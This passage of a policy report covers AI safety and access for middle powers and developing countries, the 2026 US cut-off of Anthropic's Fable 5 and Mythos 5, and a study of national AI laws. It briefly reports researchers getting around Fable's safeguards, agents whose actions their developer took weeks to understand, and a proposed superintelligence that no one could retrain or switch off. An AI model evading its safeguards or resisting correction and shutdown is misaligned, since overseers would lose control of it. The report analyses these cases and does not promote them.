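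The first reply is strong. The second explains why officials might neglect safety, but it doesn't show that safety work takes few resources. Its results do show that a government can be enthusiastic about growth and still write seriously about risk. But writing takes little effort, and a ministry with five AI specialists still has to decide whether they build a service for farmers or test one.

### An African safety agenda

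*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), by a group of researchers and practitioners from Africa, tries to show what doing both would involve. It uses an index of responsible AI that several of the group helped to compile. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index had any evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, whether by government or anyone else. The data come from 2021 to 2023, before many of the current strategies, so the number is probably higher now.

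Their plan has five parts. African governments would base AI policy on human rights and pay particular attention to the people most vulnerable to economic harm. An African AI safety institute would test locally developed models and study risks in the region. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach the public how AI works and how to question what it produces. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, supported by test sets in more than 25 African languages. Finally, the African Union would hold an annual forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. Through it, member states would publish a yearly report on incidents and negotiate jointly with foreign technology companies.

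The language tests are the best evidence that countries can pursue access and safety together. A health ministry that pays to test whether a chatbot gives correct advice in Kiswahili learns both whether it could harm patients and whether it is worth buying. Joint negotiation could also serve both aims, because the African Union's 55 member states might get a better price and better safeguards by bargaining together.

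Testing frontier models is the part of the plan where safety does compete with development. Segun and colleagues note that Africa hosts less than one per cent of the world's supercomputers, and that this makes complex evaluations difficult. An African institute would need computing power that hospitals, universities and start-ups also want, so a government could reasonably start with the work on languages.

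### Whether imported AI brings less risk

Segun and colleagues argue that a country does not avoid AI risk by building no frontier AI and using little of it. Adoption may be less widespread in Africa, they write, but the risks are no less urgent and could be more severe, because the continent has weaker defences and fewer resources.

Some of the harm doesn't depend on local adoption. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by its outsourcing association's count, and clients abroad can replace them with software whatever the Kenyan government's policy. Fraudsters in Ghana steal mobile money by using deepfakes to impersonate victims' relatives, which takes only a phone and a foreign tool. During Ghana's last presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write political comments and articles. OpenAI found the accounts and banned them. The bans protected Ghana,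 but they meant that a foreign company decided what counted as interference in its election.

Imported systems add further risks. Developers train them mainly on American and European data, so they can fail in places where their makers never tested them. Segun and colleagues give the example of Meta's content moderation, which missed hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. They also point out that a diagnostic tool is of little use when the power fails halfway through an examination. Thirty-six of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws, but many struggle to enforce them, which weakens oversight.

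Dependence on a supplier is a particular problem for the access-first view, which treats exclusion as the danger. A country that rapidly builds its public services on one American model becomes easier to exclude. The June order lasted only weeks, but a tax office or hospital that relied on Fable would have had to find a replacement at once. Choosing a Chinese supplier changes which government could cut the service off. India has responded by developing its own models, but few other countries can afford to do so.

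Loss of control is harder to judge. A country with fewer connected systems gives a runaway agent less to break into, but it probably also has fewer people who would notice. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a health ministry with two IT staff would presumably take longer. On balance, dependence on imports looks more dangerous than its low-tech image suggests, though this judgement rests on examples rather than measurement.

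Going without AI also harms people. Poverty and missing services kill people every day, and no one files an incident report. Where the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, the fair comparison for a diagnostic tool is often no diagnosis. A tool that makes more mistakes than a London specialist could still save lives there, but a safety standard written for London might forbid it. Anyone who wants to slow adoption should account for the patients who would have benefited.

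How much developing countries would benefit from AI is very uncertain. Dunya News reports estimates from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade. The IMF has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, roughly what the region gains in an ordinary year. Both estimates depend on conditions, which for the World Bank are electricity, connectivity and skills.

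If a village has no reliable power, its clinic will go without AI whether or not experts spend three months testing a new frontier model before its release. Many useful services could also run on older or smaller models that such tests would not affect. An export ban or a permanent cap on capability could harm poor countries much more, and Dar's warning about gatekeeping is persuasive against those measures. Nigeria's broader dismissal of the anxiety is less well supported, since the fraud and disinformation are already in Africa.

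The pace of adoption also matters less for some uses than for others. A ministry can switch off a chatbot for farmers the same week it starts giving bad advice, but it can't easily switch off a benefits system that depends on one foreign model and has no paper records to fall back on. Iluobe and Selvan warn that such choices are hard to reverse once the infrastructure and contracts are in place, and African governments are signing those contracts now.

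## The case for adapting, bargaining and building leverage

Some analysts think a state without a frontier developer should deal with its dependence on foreign models before anything else. They assume that American and Chinese companies will keep building more capable AI whatever the Canadian or South Korean government says. They therefore think such a state should get reliable access to frontier models and supply something the superpowers would find hard to replace.

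Much of the worry is about who has a claim on the proceeds of AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that only American voters have some power over American developers, and that the tax base that grows with AI revenue is also American. A Peruvian who loses her job to an American model can't vote in American elections and has no claim on that revenue.

Anyone who expects a severe loss of control will object that a good bargaining position is useless after a catastrophe. Leicht doubts that middle powers could prevent a catastrophe and thinks each of them should improve its bargaining position now. The value of that position depends partly on how fast AI improves, so Winter-Levy and two co-authors consider the choice under four scenarios.

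### Adapting faster and trading for access

Leicht and Ball think middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can still compete to adapt those models for use in their governments and economies on good terms. Middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, and they don't have to pay to develop the frontier models themselves. Ball has advised the White House on AI, and their proposal would suit Washington because it would keep allies buying American models.

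The two admit that some of the problems have no easy answers. A country needs contracts that guarantee its access to imported models, and public services that can use them. It also has to support its citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and from their economy to the one where the AI was built. That last problem complicates the whole programme, because the country that adopts AI fastest may also lose wages fastest.

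One way for countries to gain leverage, Leicht argues, is to control a bottleneck. If AI becomes very good at designing drugs, somebody still has to run the trials and build the factories, and he expects these scarce activities to gain value as intelligence becomes cheap. He also suggests that US allies build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American companies, on condition that any model on sale in the United States is on sale to them too. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, because a company with billions invested in Canada or Japan has its own reason to lobby against a cut-off. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise expect AI infrastructure to shape the balance of power, and think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

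A data centre gives its host country less control than its size suggests. The government could seize the building, but the company would still own the model and could stop updating it. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects that Europe would hand out permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and become more dependent on American companies as a result.

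### Four ways to manage dependence

Chatham House doesn't think a middle power has to choose between independence and surrender. Its paper on sovereign AI describes four approaches, each of which gives a state some control at a price:

| Approach | What the state does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Taiwan, the Netherlands | A large bet on which parts will matter |
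| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Little room to move if that superpower changes its mind |
| Share | Pools money, rules and buying power with other states | European Union | Members must trust and discipline one another |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where failure would hurt most | Japan, Singapore | Expensive, technically hard, and may annoy every supplier |

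The UAE gave up on full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. It had capital and energy to offer, and Chatham House thinks it got a good deal. Its paper recommends "informed dependence", in which a state puts the terms in writing, including the conditions under which its partner may suspend access, and keeps enough technical staff to be able to leave the partnership if it has to.

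Specialising also requires a state to keep the AI companies it has. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many in Britain took the sale as a compliment. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such purchases. Few officials in 2014 could have known what DeepMind would become, so a government that takes this advice will sometimes block sales that would not have mattered.

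### Pooling money and purchases

Brookings doubts that any middle power can do enough alone. It expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The EU's programme of AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, would total about €30 billion even if private investors contribute everything the EU hopes for. Many national projects are in the low billions. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 sovereign AI projects with government money in 46 countries.

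Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea work together on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and factories, a narrower aim than building a rival to ChatGPT. Buyers in these fields care about who operates a system and under which country's law, and American companies are less dominant there. China is already strong, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the group should avoid competing on price. It could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robotics.

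Governments could pay for much of this as customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but 1 per cent of it would be €20 billion, twice the public money behind the gigafactories. Companies can raise money against firm orders. Brookings points to Airbus, which had binding orders from its first customers and clear responsibility for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud, had standards committees but little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

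National projects may still be too small to matter. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, while Leicht estimates that a competitive frontier model would take about three million chips and $500 billion over four years. Brookings estimates that its own, narrower plan would cost several hundred billion dollars and acknowledges that the likely sources of public money would supply only tens of billions. Noetra's reliance on Nvidia chips also leaves it exposed to US export rules.

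Whether that is too small depends on the project's purpose. A Japanese model a year behind the frontier could keep a hospital's records system running after a cut-off, but it would help much less against an attacker with the newest American model.

### Bargaining before superintelligence

The research group Forethought plans for a more extreme future, in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States might produce 99 per cent of the world's output. In the first stage of its plan, middle powers stay economically and militarily relevant for as long as they can. The United States needs their chips and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. In exchange, they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also buy shares in the developers, or use AI so widely that the companies would lose heavily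 by cutting them off.

Countries might benefit from AI through access alone. Companies that make general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value, because customers need factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to use those technologies. Most of these are outside the United States, so most of the gains could be too. This depends on several developers competing on price, and on AI continuing to need human skills and foreign factories.

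Forethought thinks America's allies also need a threat to back up the bargain. If Washington refused them access, it says, they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. It accepts that switching to China is well outside what politicians would consider today. It also raises the idea of "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

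The threat to change sides is also least believable from Taiwan, which has the most to withhold because it makes the chips, since China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Japan's threat would be hard to believe too, because Japan sees China as a military danger. A European government could make the threat more convincingly, but US export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

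The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would press it to build superintelligence that refuses to help any state overpower another. Americans could still become as rich as they liked. They would give up only the ability to conquer other countries, which they say they don't want to do.

Forethought acknowledges that the promise would bind future presidents only if none of them could retrain the system, switch it off or replace it, which means permanently handing political and military power to an AI. That is close to the outcome that people worried about loss of control want to prevent. Verification would also be very hard, because inspectors would have to judge whether the AI could resist the US government. Forethought's nearer-term requests are more practical. Allies could ask to see the rules of behaviour for the AI systems that the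 US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

### Keeping both superpowers interested

Some states would rather not choose between the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical ability and ties to both superpowers. Tran argues that uncertainty about AI is a resource for these states.

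Even the developer of a large model can't fully explain its behaviour, and the United States and China can't reliably check each other's abilities or promises. Tran therefore expects authority to move towards whoever runs trusted audits and certification. Medicine works in a similar way, because regulators approve drugs on trial evidence without always knowing how the drugs work. A country that both superpowers trusted could do the certifying and help to translate between their rules.

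Swing states also gain by waiting, because nobody knows which technology or set of rules will win, and an early commitment could lock a country into the wrong one. So they delay, side with each power on some matters, and keep both hoping for more. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* describes a similar practice, in which middle powers work with either superpower when it suits them while building separate channels to reduce their exposure.

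Kazakhstan has kept ties with both superpowers by signing the American-led Pax Silica and joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". According to Brookings, the immediate target was the Chinese organisation. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it does, countries like Kazakhstan may have to choose between the two, because hedging works only while each superpower prefers a half-committed partner to none.

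### The access restrictions of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The programme, Project Glasswing, at first took only American participants, which annoyed foreign diplomats, according to Kerry. When Anthropic proposed widening it to 120 organisations, the White House objected. Officials worried about misuse and that extra users would slow the model down for the US government, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported.

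On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries. The company estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing a scarce tool by the number of people at risk is sensible, but it favours large countries and global suppliers. Peru has about 34 million people, so a power company that serves only Peru could not reach that scale.

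A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, whether they were abroad or on Anthropic's own staff in California. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models remained available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

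American organisations that run critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government on 30 June to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Some early participants kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, but Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic withdrew its invitation to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

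No foreign government could have learned of this risk by reading American law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. Three of its published opinions had treated remote use of software as outside its powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

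The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. So the order denied America's allies an ability that, at least for this task, they could have got from a Chinese model.

Aligning with the United States did little to protect anyone. Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica and the UAE had joined Stargate, but the order made no exception for them. A data centre on Canadian soil wouldn't have helped Canadians either, because the order restricted who could use the models, wherever the servers were. Leicht's hope that companies would lobby for their foreign customers proved more realistic, as Anthropic worked to restore access and succeeded within three weeks. But Anthropic credits a new safeguard and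 closer cooperation with the US government, and there is no sign that pressure from allies made the difference.

Countries with several AI suppliers had the least to fear, provided at least one wasn't American. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) reported that Cohere, the Canadian developer, received a "huge" number of enquiries after the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed that relying too much on certain models leaves countries vulnerable.

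Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it disappeared, so hardly any public service could have depended on it. Losing a model that a country had used for two years would be far more disruptive. The episode is better evidence of what Washington is willing to do than of how much damage a cut-off would do. In May, Leicht had predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

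### Whether access buys silence

A government that has just negotiated access to American models may hesitate to criticise the companies that make them. The draft State Department letter somewhat supports this worry. It doesn't name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a safety institution that middle powers set up for themselves.

The evidence so far is mixed. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica and did not sign the Call for Control. Kazakhstan and the European Commission signed it, even though Kazakhstan and the EU are also in Pax Silica. The UAE, which has one of the closest AI partnerships with the United States, signed too. A deal with the United States evidently doesn't rule out speaking up. But the Call asks for little that would hurt American companies, and no ally has yet tested what would happen if it demanded a halt to a training run.

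Supporters of bargaining can reply that Washington ignores countries that have nothing to offer, so a state that wants to be heard on safety needs leverage first. Forethought wants middle powers to use that leverage for safety too, by demanding a slowdown if the United States heads for total dominance. It also warns that their bargaining power will shrink as the American lead grows. A government that waits to object may find that nobody needs its chips any more, which is a reason to make safety a condition of the access deals that governments are negotiating now.

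### Who has something to withhold

A supplier's leverage depends on how quickly its customer could find a replacement and how the customer could retaliate. Taiwan is strongest on the first measure because TSMC has no close rival. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, so it could hardly threaten to stop shipping chips. It benefits more from Washington's interest in keeping its chip factories safe.

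South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The American company Micron makes it too, but could not replace the Korean supply quickly. Japan supplies wafers, materials and production equipment. Stockpiles would soften the effect of a Japanese embargo at first, but American companies would have to replace many specialised products at once. Both countries depend on American chips, cloud services and military protection, and Washington could withhold any of these in response. Partly for that reason, Brookings warns them not to use their exports as weapons. Forethought would have them do so if necessary, and Conjecture and ControlAI would have them use the same exports to stop the development of superintelligence.

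Kenya has much less to bargain with. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage, and thinks AI may disrupt even the digital work they have been moving into. Kenya's geothermal power could attract data centres, but a company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere.

Copper gives Peru little leverage over AI companies, even though Peru is one of the world's largest producers and data centres need copper for wiring and power equipment. Chile and other countries also sell it, and it is a small part of a data centre's cost. If Peru stopped exporting copper, AI companies would pay a little more, while Peru would lose its largest source of export income. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes access to chips and data centres as a means of diplomatic pressure, and Peru is exposed to that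 pressure.

How much this matters depends on what the superpowers do with AI. If they sell it freely, as Leicht points out, a country mainly needs money to buy it. If they share it only with trusted partners, a country has to be hard to replace and able to guard the technology, and Kenya and Peru would struggle with both. The June order was a step toward that kind of restriction.

Countries that depend on foreign AI can still limit the harm if a supplier cuts them off. Several Chinese developers release near-frontier models for download, and no government can withdraw a copy that a country such as Kenya already has, although Kenya would need computers and staff to run it. Chatham House recommends requiring suppliers' systems to work with one another, and setting aside money and backup contracts in case a supplier cuts a country off. Peru's health ministry, for example, could require every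 AI supplier to hand over its data in a form that a competitor can use, and practise switching suppliers once a year.

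## Whether national laws reach the companies that build the models

A ministry can write terms into a contract only when it is the customer, but a law could bind every company that offers an AI model in the country. Countries such as South Korea and Kenya have a strong reason to legislate if their laws can make an American developer test or change a model. Laws that bind only the local banks or clinics using the model can still prevent careless use, but they can't correct faults that arose in training.

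A national law may have little effect on a model's developer because it does not apply to companies abroad, or because its penalties are too small to matter to them. It may also regulate only how AI is used. A rule about how hospitals use a chatbot, for example, does not require the developer to change the model. Lawyers usually call the company that makes or sells an AI system its provider, and the organisation that uses it its deployer. A law's effect on developers depends largely on which of the two it places duties on.

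### How the twenty-jurisdiction study worked

The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU. The sample includes two EU members, France and Germany, and ranges from Japan and the UK to Peru and Kenya. The researchers counted only documents published by 30 July 2026 that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. They found 101, containing 382 relevant provisions, and sorted these into four areas:

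- duties to assess systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole sector or society
- duties to evaluate a model or verify claims about it
- prohibitions, along with any arrangements for noticing a breach
- duties to report serious incidents

Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 cases where they found no rule. Most legal surveys leave these blank, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked. The team logged an absence only after searching the publications of every relevant ministry and regulator, and after an outside expert had reviewed the country's results. A better search could still overturn some of these findings, particularly in Korean, Arabic or Hebrew, where the team relied on AI translation. The study leaves out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. The researchers took their definitions partly from EU law,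 so the EU was likely to score well.

### What the study found outside the EU

Most of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions in at least three of the areas. The total is sixteen according to the paper's abstract and fifteen according to its conclusion. The difference appears to be Taiwan, which has a provision on evaluation according to the results table but not the text. Excluding the EU, France and Germany, all three of which are in that total, twelve or thirteen of the remaining seventeen have provisions in at least three areas, so this breadth isn't just an effect of EU law.

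Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, and France and Germany have none of their own. Brazil and the UK together have 30 of the remaining 59, but Brazil's are in criminal, court and election rules, and none of the UK's binds the provider of a general-purpose model. Seven of the seventeen non-EU jurisdictions, including Japan, Switzerland and Kenya, have no binding instrument on general-purpose AI.

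Six of 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But the paper's findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty that reaches the company that built the model, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two statements. EU law requires providers of the riskiest models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the European AI Office can fine providers that don't. The paper treats this as the minimum for compelling a developer to show that it has tested a model, and the abstract's claim is correct by that standard.

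Reporting requirements are even weaker. Outside the EU, no provider is currently required by law to report a serious AI incident. Only three provisions in the study state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. A regulator can enforce a ban on a use only once somebody has misused the system. It could test a model for a banned capability before release, but none of the bans in the study states how capable a model must be for the ban to apply.

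Some regulators put pressure on developers through their customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the banks it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Its guidance isn't law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A large bank can then demand evidence from the developer as a condition of buying. This approach can miss AI failures because financial regulators designed their reporting rules for other problems. A failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger any of them.

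Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on how people deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of these states already do, and think they chose a different target rather than tried and failed to regulate models. That view is fair to the governments, but their choice also means that most national law outside the EU applies to users of AI and doesn't reach the companies that build the models.

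### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the main exception. It binds companies that develop AI models and companies that build services on them, and it applies to systems outside the country that affect Korean users or markets, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Act covers high-impact AI, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of high-performance AI, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. It bans no type of AI outright, as the Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes. The US government seems to accept that the Act applies to American companies, since the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises them to check that they comply before they launch a product.

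The safety duties are the ones that concern frontier developers. They apply only to a model that was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is state of the art, and meets a test of how severe its risks are. The model's operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The operator must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

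In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world met the computing threshold, according to Asia Business Daily. That is probably out of date, since California law now uses the same figure to define a frontier developer. But the threshold is ten times the EU's, and a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that very few models will ever meet it.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, whom the ministry can summon, if it is large enough. Under the draft decree, according to Mondaq, that means total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first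 year. Bad publicity or the loss of Korean customers is a far greater risk to a frontier developer than the fine.

Ten months into South Korea's AI Basic Act, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized it for leaving unclear which businesses have which duties, Kim (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang also said that the Act lacks proper procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident.

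Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, has no penalties. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government policy, and the government can study cases in which misuse of AI has violated people's rights and give the companies guidance. The act's duties do not depend on a computing threshold or risk class. The law is in force, but Schwab and colleagues do not count it as binding law on general-purpose AI.

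Japan's procurement rules are more demanding. Under a guideline revised in June 2026, ministries that buy generative AI must check it before release and after major model updates, and suppliers must meet the requirements to win the contract. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", a reading that has more to do with Japanese institutions than with the wording of the guidance. The guideline can reach foreign developers, but only those that want to sell to the Japanese government.

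### Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

Brazil's AI bill would bind both developers and deployers. Providers would have to assess risks and report serious incidents, though regulators would set the reporting deadline. According to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, fines could reach 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2 per cent of annual revenue.

The bill would also regulate training by requiring companies to pay for the copyrighted works they use to train commercial systems. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that the technology industry says training would move abroad and undermine 23 billion reais of government investment in AI. Frontier training already happens abroad, so the threat is mainly to the industry Brazil hopes to build.

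Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill unanimously in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not, and it had set no new date by late August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The government has also had to propose a second bill to set up the regulatory system, because only the executive may propose such a system. If the deputies change the main bill significantly, the Senate must vote on it again, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*.

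Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner, who would sort systems into four classes from unacceptable to minimal risk. Systems used in critical sectors such as healthcare, finance or public administration would count as high-risk. Their providers and deployers would have to assess the risks, including risks to human rights, before deployment. Anyone who deployed such a system without a risk assessment could be fined up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), jailed for up to two years, or both, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Company directors who knew about the offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty.

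TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act and would let the Commissioner see training data. That power would be hard to use against a company whose offices and servers are in California. The Senate's digest mentions no duty for foreign providers to keep a representative in Kenya, and the threat of prison mostly affects people who live there. An opinion article, The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, proposes requiring foreign providers to at least study local effects before they deploy systems trained on Kenyan data. By late August the bill was at its second reading with no recorded vote, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*.

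Nigeria's digital economy bill would require annual impact assessments for high-stakes systems, with fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 per cent of revenue. In January, WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) forecast that it would become law by March. In June the Senate was still "nearing passage" of the bill, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Schwab and colleagues list it as unenacted in August.

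The countries that have proposed the heaviest penalties have not passed their bills. South Korea has passed a law that applies to developers, but the fines it allows are very small.

### A chatbot that helps plan an attack

Suppose a man in Busan asks an American company's chatbot how to disable a waterworks, and it gives him useful advice. The police arrest him before he acts.

Korean law applies to the company because its chatbot has users in Korea, but the chatbot probably isn't high-impact AI. CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists the production of drinking water as a high-impact use, but this covers AI used to run a waterworks, not to plan an attack on one. The company's safety duties therefore depend on whether the model counts as high-performance. If it does, the company should already have assessed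 and reduced the risk of this kind of misuse.

The company would not have to report the incident to anyone. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice would add incident reporting with deadlines, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but the government was still consulting on it when the study appeared in August. Even then, the company might not have to report a foiled attack, because none of the binding rules covered in the study requires anyone to report a near miss.

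If the ministry thought the company had neglected its duties, it could order the company to correct the breach. The company could retrain the model or add a filter that blocks such questions, or it might argue that a better risk plan was enough. If it ignored the order, it would owe at most $20,000.

If the man were in Mombasa instead and Kenya had passed its bill, the Commissioner would first have to decide how to classify the chatbot, because a general chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk sectors. The digest lists no duty to report an incident. A member of the public could complain, and the Commissioner could then investigate, demand information from the provider and issue an enforcement notice.

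A notice would work best against a Kenyan company that had built the chatbot into its own app. The company could switch the feature off the same day, and the model would keep running unchanged everywhere else. If the man had used the American company's website, the Commissioner could send the notice to California, but the digest describes no way to make the company obey it.

The EU has powers that both countries lack. Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can itself evaluate a model, require changes to reduce the risk, or take the model off the European market. Other countries could make some use of those powers. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep its own database of incidents, organised under the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, and share it with the Office. Kenya could then send its evidence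 to the Office, but the Office would decide whether to act on it.

Every reporting duty in the study requires a single organisation to report on its own systems, and no public body is responsible for combining the reports. If the same chatbot had helped people in five countries, there is no guarantee that anyone outside the company would find out.

### Whether rules spread from one market to others

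Europe's data protection law changed how companies handled personal data far beyond Europe. Once companies had rebuilt their systems to comply, they had little reason to maintain separate ones with weaker protections for everyone else. Governments that copy EU rules, or rely on them as Switzerland does, hope that AI law will work the same way.

Christoph (2026), in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, doubts that the Act will change what developers do outside Europe. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and giving customers elsewhere the minimum. Running two standards is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models,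 where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if regulators specify those changes early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) argues in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* that Kenyans would get safer models without passing a law if developers signed the EU's code. The code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so a developer that signs would follow the code worldwide. The code doesn't bind companies that don't sign it.

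The two arguments are about different kinds of rule. A company can easily write a risk report for one country only, but changes made in training apply in every country where the model is used. Filters that block dangerous requests fall in between, because a company can switch them on or off by country. It would have little reason to switch off a filter that blocked requests for help planning attacks, unless the filter also blocked many harmless questions and annoyed customers.

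Most rules outside the EU have only local effects. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticises the Korean Act for burdening companies with reports on their processes instead of judging how well their systems perform. A developer could meet many of the Act's requirements by producing a report for Korea, without changing its model. In the wider study, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so much of the paperwork stays inside the company that wrote it.

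Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new safeguard after the June cut-off, which is evidence that safety changes can spread across countries. But the US government had been able to stop Anthropic from offering the model to anyone, whereas South Korea could at most close its own market. A small country's threat to close its market is weak, because a developer may leave rather than alter a model for a few customers.

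Developers would find it harder to withdraw from several countries with the same requirements than from one. Current rules differ. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside South Korea's safety rules. Most other countries define what their rules cover in words, such as AI that generates text or images, and these definitions are harder to align than a number. It may be easier to start with government purchasing. If Japan, Canada and Australia asked suppliers for the same test results, a developer could run the tests once, and any fixes it made to win those contracts would probably remain in place for all users.

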